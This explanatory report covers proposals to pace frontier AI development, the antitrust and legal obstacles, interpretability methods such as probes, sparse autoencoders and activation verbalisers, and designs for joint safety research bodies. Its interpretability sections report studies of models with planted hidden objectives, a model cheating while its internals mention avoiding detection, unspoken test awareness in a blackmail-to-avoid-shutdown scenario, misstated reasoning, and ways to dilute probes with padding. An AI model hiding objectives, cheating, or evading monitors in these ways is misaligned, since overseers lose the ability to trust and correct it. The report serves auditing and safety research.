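When one company waits alone, the main effect is that it falls behind its competitors. American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase the leader's whole lead. Dawn reported that Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing to race, whatever the others choose.

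AI companies could agree to limit the pace of development. Amodei wrote in September that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily on standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise among rivals to delay better products closely resembles such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and suggested limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

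Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public support alone is fairly weak evidence, since American courts usually require proof of an agreement, not just similar statements by rivals. A signed pact with dates and limits would give plaintiffs a much stronger case. The lawsuit may therefore discourage the detailed commitments that would make a slowdown verifiable.

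In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies need a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might well be enough for sharing test methods or incident reports, but it would be a weak basis for agreeing not to train a model. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a private agreement.

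The government may not be able to impose such a wait without Congress. Lifland and colleagues believe it could require pacing today with little preparation, but another reader of their blog pointed out that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps. Officials would have to stretch emergency economic powers or a law designed to increase wartime production, and companies would probably sue.

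### The case for a ban and the case against any limit

Some politicians think slowing down is not nearly enough. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who needs to brake and not just ease off the accelerator.

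A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories and authorise advanced development, and its secretary could keep updating the definition of advanced AI. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for a decade, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. In practice, the limits would depend mostly on licensing, because nobody can tell in advance exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence. The department would have to set its threshold well below the dangerous level and refuse some models that would have been harmless.

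The table supports one objection to Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case at all, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

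Amodei considers a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to succeed, or how he would notice if he were wrong. Zvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. This matters because the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China doesn't join.

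Others expect even a modest American limit to give China the lead, and Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers the most detailed response to this fear. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, but American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's outputs, seems to account for much of the difference. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

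This is a good argument for a short wait, but it depends on how much Chinese developers keep copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have reduced the data others harvest from its models by 90–99%. If such measures keep working, China should fall further behind at first, and the United States would have more room to slow down. But with less copying, an American slowdown would then do little to hold China back, and a long one could erase the lead.

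Other critics think limits would mainly protect the leading companies. The analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the common complaint about the cost of compliance. This criticism is strongest against a freeze or a licence for every new entrant. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders while other companies caught up.

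Anthropic's record gives critics some reason to doubt its motives. Amodei now writes that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken existing liability. But Bullock, quoted by Common Dreams, said the only federal bill the company had backed was the AEGIS Act, its own October draft, which did none of what Amodei's essay describes. He proposed that someone write a strong bill and Anthropic then publicly support or oppose it. Two days later, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a draft that included limits on the growth of capabilities.

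## How researchers examine a model's internals

Any limit on capability or risk requires someone to assess the model, and developers do this mostly by observing its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model in every possible environment.

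Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They need white-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. They hope that when a model gives a misleading answer, its internals will still contain traces of the truth.

### Activations and directions

When a model processes a token, each layer of its network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a new list to the next layer. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record the activations. Interpreting them is much harder because each list contains thousands of unlabelled numbers.

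Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives a well-known example from the lists that represent words. Subtracting the list for France from the list for Paris gives a direction that leads from a country to its capital, and adding it to the list for Italy gives Rome.

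The arithmetic is easier to follow with three numbers. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a tiny model's activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. This list defines a "cat" direction. To see how strongly a new activation points that way, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results:

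Activation (0.7, 0.1, 0.4): 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70

Activation (0.1, 0.9, 0): 0.8 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.08

The first text is much more likely to be about cats.

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude kept bringing up the bridge whatever people asked. This showed that the direction influenced the model's output, whereas a high score alone might have been a coincidence.

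### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns one such direction from labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to spot users asking for help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash and recorded the activations at a middle layer. The simplest probe, a linear one, turns them into a probability:

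Score = w · (average activation over all tokens) + b

Probability of an attack = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Here w is the direction, the dot stands for the multiply-and-add step above, and b is a constant. The training loss is −log(probability) for each harmful prompt and −log(1 − probability) for each harmless one. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the total loss. The developer then chooses a threshold above which the system intervenes.

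Probes cost very little to run because the model computes its activations anyway. The best ones did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe's answer when it was confident and sending the other 8% or so of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a combination that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Google now uses such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

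Their main weakness is input that differs from the training examples, especially long input. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens. Ten of them form a harmful request and score 4 each, while the other ten score −1 each. With b at zero, the average is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If the user adds 980 harmless tokens that also score −1, the average falls to −0.95 and the probability to 28%, though the request hasn't changed. One of DeepMind's new designs scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which largely solves this problem. None of the designs did much to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

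A probe can also learn the wrong thing. If all the harmful examples are rude, it may learn to detect rudeness instead of harm. And researchers have to think of a danger and collect examples of it before they can train a probe to detect it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers wanted a method that would find concepts nobody had thought to look for. They first hoped each neuron, a single entry in the list, would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One explanation, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is superposition, meaning that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons.

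A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for those directions without labels. Its input is a large collection of activations. For each activation x, one half of the SAE computes a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. The other half tries to rebuild x by adding up the matching directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

Rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

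The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which makes the SAE represent each activation with only a few features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, usually with another model's help. The method scaled up quickly, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations.

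The researcher has to choose λ, and the choice affects which features the SAE finds. Suppose one description of an activation has a squared error of 1 and feature strengths that add up to 30, while a simpler description has an error of 4 and strengths that add up to 10. The detailed description has the lower loss when λ is 0.1 (4 versus 5), but the simpler one does when λ is 0.2 (6 versus 7). This is one reason to doubt that an SAE recovers the model's "true" concepts. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might also activate on vaguely awe-inspiring text or on text with no logical connection to God.

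### Attribution graphs

An SAE can show which concepts are active but not how one leads to another. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the aim as tracing the step-by-step computation behind a model's response to a single prompt. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the network that imitates them using sparse features, much like those of an SAE.
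2. They run one prompt and record which features become active.
3. For each pair of connected features, they multiply the strength of the earlier one by the weight of the connection, which gives its contribution to the later one.
4. They remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer.
5. They change a feature in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

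Suppose researchers ask a model for the capital of the country where the Rhine reaches the sea. The graph might show a Netherlands feature with a strength of 3, connected to an Amsterdam feature by a weight of 0.5, so the first contributes 1.5 to the second. If the researchers replace the Netherlands feature with an Egypt feature and the model answers "Cairo", they have good evidence that the graph is right about this step.

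According to a summary by Inc. Russia, Anthropic found that when Claude wrote poetry, it chose rhyming words in advance and built the line towards them. Claude also did sums along several paths at once, but described a different method when asked. A model's own account of its reasoning may therefore be unreliable.

Each graph covers only one prompt, so an auditor could spend a long time on one answer and learn little about the next. The substitute doesn't imitate the network perfectly, and the full graphs are enormous. In an online exchange with Sam Marks of Anthropic, one of the DeepMind researchers welcomed the tools for pruning them but thought some manual adjustment might be necessary.

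### Putting activations into words

The newest methods train a language model to read activations and describe them in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert recorded activations into a prompt, followed by a question such as whether the original text expresses a positive sentiment. The oracle that answers is a copy of the model under study, trained on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples it answered questions about the model's instructions, and in others it predicted the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one H100 chip, which an outside evaluator could easily afford.

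Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses no questions or known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation's original numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted numbers are close to the originals.

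This training does not directly reward true explanations, so the two copies could settle on a private code in which a false sentence still lets the reconstructor produce the right numbers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found signs of this in a very small public model, Pythia-160M. About 48% of the words that the verbaliser stated about the text were "grounded" in the activation, but only 6% were true. When the researchers trained the underlying model to make its activations easier to decode, the share that were true rose to 44%. An ordinary probe that recovered as many words from the same activations was right about 80% of the time, so the verbaliser still failed to convey much of the information they contained.

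The text's tone can also mislead. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the "inner monologue" voice comes partly from the initial training examples, which Anthropic produced by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. A sentence such as "I should hide this" may therefore identify an activation's topic correctly but take its first-person form from those examples.

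### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers need a problem with a known answer to find out whether any of these methods help. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had teams with different levels of access search for it. This setup, known as an auditing game, has since become a standard test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the game and its later results. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one underlying motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor won by identifying the motivation. In the earlier experiments, some interpretability tools let the auditor win by leading them to the training data that had caused the behaviour. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning and doesn't look inside the model, had proved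 a good alternative. A regulator limited to one kind of access might therefore do better to ask for the training data than for the activations.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts that the detector hadn't seen in training. If SAEs had found the model's real concepts, a detector that used a few of them should have worked well on unfamiliar prompts. It did worse than a linear probe on the raw activations, and the team put fundamental SAE research on hold. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried SAEs on several other tasks, including finding misleading patterns in data, and matched the results with simpler methods. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising early results kept disappearing once they looked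 hard for a strong alternative.

Marks thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a detector that used its features might not cope with unfamiliar prompts much better than an ordinary probe. He saw no very strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that several other practical tests had also failed and that good uses shouldn't be so hard to find. Marks is right about what the one experiment can show, but a regulator mostly wants to know which tool works better on a given task. For recognising known kinds of misuse, the ordinary probe worked better and took less compute.

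In the 2026 version of Anthropic's game, the auditors were AI agents without access to the data used to implant the motivation. They won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a big improvement, but auditors with an NLA still missed the motivation in at least 85% of their attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to play the word game Taboo, in which each model gave hints about a secret word but was never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where models followed encoded instructions while hiding them, the improvement was smaller, from 52% to 59%. Having the model continue a sentence beginning "The secret is…", which requires no access to activations,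 worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

### Audits of models before release

Finding a planted secret is a controlled exercise, but real models may have problems that nobody planted. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the NLA helped staff find the training data responsible. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA's explanations referred to avoiding detection.

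The most important finding for outside evaluators was that Claude can show signs of suspecting a test without saying so. In one simulated scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the NLA produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Similar signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during programming, where the model also never mentioned a test. They appeared 26% of the time on problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of the time in conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data.

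These figures have two possible explanations. The model's activations may represent that it is being tested, as Anthropic believes. Or the verbaliser, which is also a capable language model, may recover the text of an artificial-looking scenario from the activation and infer for itself that the scenario is a test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for the general problem that a verbaliser can reproduce the text the model is processing without revealing anything further. The low figure for real conversations fits both explanations, because those conversations look less like tests to any reader, including the verbaliser.

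*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* also offers some evidence against the second explanation. Its researchers took verbalisers trained on four public models and applied them to copies that had learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14–27% of positions across the twelve copies. Copying alone can't explain this, since the word was never in the text, though a clever reader could sometimes guess the word from the hints. The result is also useful to auditors, who wouldn't have to train a new verbaliser for every modified version of a model.

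Anthropic doesn't treat a single NLA explanation as proof, because some have included details that weren't in the conversation, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Staff look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also warns that such explanations can be incomplete or factually wrong. NLAs are also limited by the computation they require, since they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 3 million tokens.

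Developers may soon have to rely more on methods for examining a model's internals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only the text will miss more if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

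### Finding a problem and ruling one out

When an interpretability tool points to a problem, an auditor can often check whether it is real. If an explanation mentions cheating, the auditor can look for altered files. If a direction in the model's activations seems to cause a behaviour, researchers can steer the model along it and see whether the behaviour changes. Checking a false lead wastes time, but the lead needn't mislead anyone for long.

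As with ordinary tests, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden harmful objective, and d the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then:

Probability of an objective after a clean audit = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 15%, the best rate in Anthropic's game, a clean audit lowers the probability only to 8.6%. If d were 90%, it would fall to 1.1%. Repeating the audit helps only if each attempt has a new chance of finding the objective, so ten clean audits are no better than one when the tool can't detect that kind of objective.

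The game may understate what auditors can do, since an auditor who fails to identify the model's underlying motivation could still notice the chocolate and the requests for tips. But it was also easier than real life because the model's objective drove dozens of habits. An objective that affects behaviour once in a million conversations would leave far fewer clues.

Researchers who understand only part of a network could miss a dangerous plan. Nanda told Hindustan Times in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that a neuron with a harmless meaning could still form part of such a plan in combination with another neuron. To rule out the plan, researchers would need to know how the parts work together, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

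### What a regulator could use today

Probes are the easiest method to regulate, because a regulator can count their errors. It could keep a secret set of harmful and harmless prompts, run them through a developer's system, and record how many harmful prompts the probe missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. The results would apply only to the kinds of attack in the set, so the regulator would need to keep adding new kinds.

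Verbalisers and attribution graphs are more useful for investigations. After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, a regulator could require the developer to preserve the model and the activations recorded during the attack, and have its own experts look for the cause. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has put significant work into such investigations, including that of the British test in which Mythos 5 targeted real people. An explanation in words could help investigators decide where to look, but they should confirm it before a regulator fines anyone.

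No current method could support a certificate that a model has no hidden objective. A regulator could still test how good an auditor's tools are by supplying a batch of models, some with planted problems, without revealing which. The auditor's success rate would give an estimate of d, and the clean models would show how often the tools raise false alarms. Developers should also keep the detection tools used in such tests out of training, because training a model until a probe stops firing may remove the signal without removing the behaviour.

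Examining a model's internals requires access, which outside experts have only recently begun to get. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, is allowed to publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

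### The 2027 goal and the dispute over neurons

In 2025 Dario Amodei hoped that interpretability would be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, in Longterm Wiki's wording of Anthropic's target. Present results are well short of this. A tool that finds a planted objective in 15% of attempts is not reliable, and nobody knows how many unplanted problems remain to be found. Progress could be rapid, since the success rate in the same game was below 3% without NLAs, but certifying a model as safe would require much more than another fivefold improvement on one test.

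The leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the past year. Lindsey writes that it once aimed mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding may still be possible, but Anthropic needs tools for the models it already has, and a complete theory might arrive too late to help with them.

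Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever fully understand what happens inside neural networks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he didn't expect anyone ever to interpret it, "for fundamental reasons", according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. He had more hope for designing AI that reaches its answers in a way that can be broken down into understandable parts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a similar worry from Anthropic's Chris Olah, a founder of the field, who said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

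On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the pessimists had misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a seemingly arbitrary mixture. Cammarata found that it also responded to foxes and V-shaped flames, so it probably detects pointed shapes. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports an estimate of about 90% for the newer Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately.

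If Cammarata is right, SAEs were partly a solution to a problem that networks don't have, and researchers could study the neurons directly. A second Goodfire post supports this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of network raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. But that loss is an average over ordinary text, so it reveals little about rare behaviour, which a safety auditor most needs to find. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the result holds for those laboratories' models.

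Reactions to the work varied. An OpenAI employee called it a possible "major moment in scientific history", while Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Cammarata calls the audit of language models preliminary.

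The better defence of interpretability doesn't depend on this dispute. Marks argues that if the field will ever be useful, rough and incomplete methods should already be useful, and the probes in Gemini suggest that they are. He sees most of its value in cases where researchers can't collect the right labelled examples. A model might give the answer it has computed to be correct, or the answer its human judge is likely to believe. The two answers differ only when the judge is wrong, and then the label is wrong too. Behavioural tests therefore can't easily separate the two mechanisms, but the mechanisms might look different inside the model. A DeepMind researcher replied that with enough effort people could probably create the examples they need. That will get harder as models take on problems whose answers no human can check.

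## How a joint research programme could be organised

Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed many of the best methods for examining a model's internals, because they have the weights, computers and specialists. But each company mostly studies its own models and decides what to publish. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that AI safety is a public good, which companies and countries tend to underfund because everyone benefits regardless of who pays. It proposes an international "Safety Project" with enough computers, engineers and access to models to attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

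People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean quite different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the name and finds no consistent view of the organisation's form or purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes versions that include a computing centre for any large AI project, a centre for public goods such as clean energy, and a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems.

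The table compares four ways to organise the research. The column on a central laboratory follows *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The column on an exclusive project follows the plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023).

| | Central laboratory | Network of national institutes | Research fund | Exclusive project |
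|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EU, member countries and companies | Each government, for its own institute | Governments, charities and companies | Member states |
| Who has white-box access | Cleared staff, full members and some licensed companies | Whoever a developer lets in | Anyone, but only to models with published weights | A small group of vetted scientists |
| Where the computers stand | A central site and hubs in several countries | In each country | In commercial data centres | One isolated site in a neutral country |
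| Who owns the results | The laboratory, with a share for some funders | Each institute, with joint guidance published | Normally the researchers' institutions | The project, which shares the benefits among members |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion | Exclusion from joint work | Loss of funding | A ban on chip exports to the offender |

### A central laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed laboratory would need €30–35 billion over the first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. National representatives would set the strategy and leave daily decisions to the staff. The founders would include EU countries and trusted non-EU countries such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more and could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would get cloud products and less sensitive research.

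Some research would take place at universities and companies across Europe, under programme directors who could hire and award grants quickly. Work that could help an attacker would stay with in-house teams at a secure site. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. As its models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to selected companies, and eventually it would let customers use the models only through its own servers. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access or its membership.

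The plan is detailed, but safety research is only part of it. The laboratory would also build cutting-edge models, develop applications and hardware, and make Europe more competitive. Its researchers would gain a frontier-scale model that no company could withdraw. But if the laboratory succeeded, the world would have another frontier developer, whose member governments would want a return on their €30 billion. A government that only wanted better interpretability tools could get them for much less money.

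Setting up a joint laboratory could also take too long. The Centre for Future Generations wants to use the legal form of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, which began work ten months after it was proposed. But European auditors found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, bringing its staff to 36. A laboratory competing with Anthropic for researchers would have to recruit much faster.

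The EU's plans have so far been mostly about computing capacity. According to Reddel and Pataki's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (2024), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council in July 2024 that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced €20 billion of EU money for an AI investment partnership, as part of a €200 billion total from the EU, industry and others. In Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025), Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's scientific computing centre, said the EU should make better use of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel". In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic, so Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could be left out.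 The Centre for Future Generations has since suggested that RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science, could become the research hub of its proposed laboratory.

### A network of institutes

Governments already have a network of AI institutes, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

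The institutes have run three joint tests. The first, a pilot in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, and test software from Britain and Singapore. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second test, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The published lists of participants for the second and third tests include every member except the United States.

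Joint tests are useful because small differences in method can produce very different results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report 89% (1 − 0.8^10) for the same model. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guidance on best practice, which covers settings, scoring and how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities.

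The institutes still have to decide how much to tell each other and the public. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods as fully as they can but withhold details such as biological test questions and working jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). Withholding test questions also keeps them out of training data, where a model could learn the answers.

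A network costs little and can start with the resources each country already has. But all three exercises tested models' behaviour, and a shared method for scoring answers doesn't give the members access to a model's activations. To do much interpretability research together, they would need a joint budget and agreements with developers.

### A fund for many groups

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute set up in 2025, pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under human control. It began with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its other backers include Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

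Many more researchers applied in the first round than the fund could support. The AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. The funded projects are in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also receive computing credits and expert advice. The government planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

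OpenAI says its contribution to an independent alignment research fund gives it no influence over which projects are chosen. It argues in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that outside researchers can explore ideas that don't suit any one organisation's plans. The fund supports work in fields such as cryptography, economics and game theory, some of which might matter even if today's way of building models turns out to be a dead end. A central laboratory could also pursue unusual ideas, but its managers would be under pressure to use the expensive computers it had bought.

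The fund's main weakness for interpretability research is limited access to model internals. Credits for a commercial model pay for more queries, but they don't let researchers see its activations, which stay on the company's servers. Grantees can freely examine open models, but they can't test whether a method works on the newest closed models unless the developer agrees.

The US government has promised public money for interpretability too. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the military research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, but gave no budget. The plan also led to new goals for a research consortium of about 280 members run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*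 reports that the consortium dropped "safety" from its name and that NIST has published no record of its meetings or achievements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members' cooperation has produced anything.

### A single project with a monopoly

MAGIC is a 2023 proposal for an international body that would be the only one allowed to build the most advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a threshold, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP. That was already low, and DeepSeek's V3, trained fairly cheaply a year later, used about three times as much.

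MAGIC's scientists would first try to make a provably safe system about as capable as the models of 2023. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. After passing strict background checks, they would work in separate groups in a building cut off from the internet, possibly in Singapore. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Even member governments would receive research only after MAGIC had vetted it, though they would all share in benefits such as new medicines. The plan does not specify a budget.

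This design would end the race between developers, at least among members, and give staff full access to everything they studied. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that centralising the research could make it less inventive, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also leave open how governments would come to accept the ban. Their security argument is too optimistic. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed some 130,000 people, as proof that a big project can keep secrets, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside it passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

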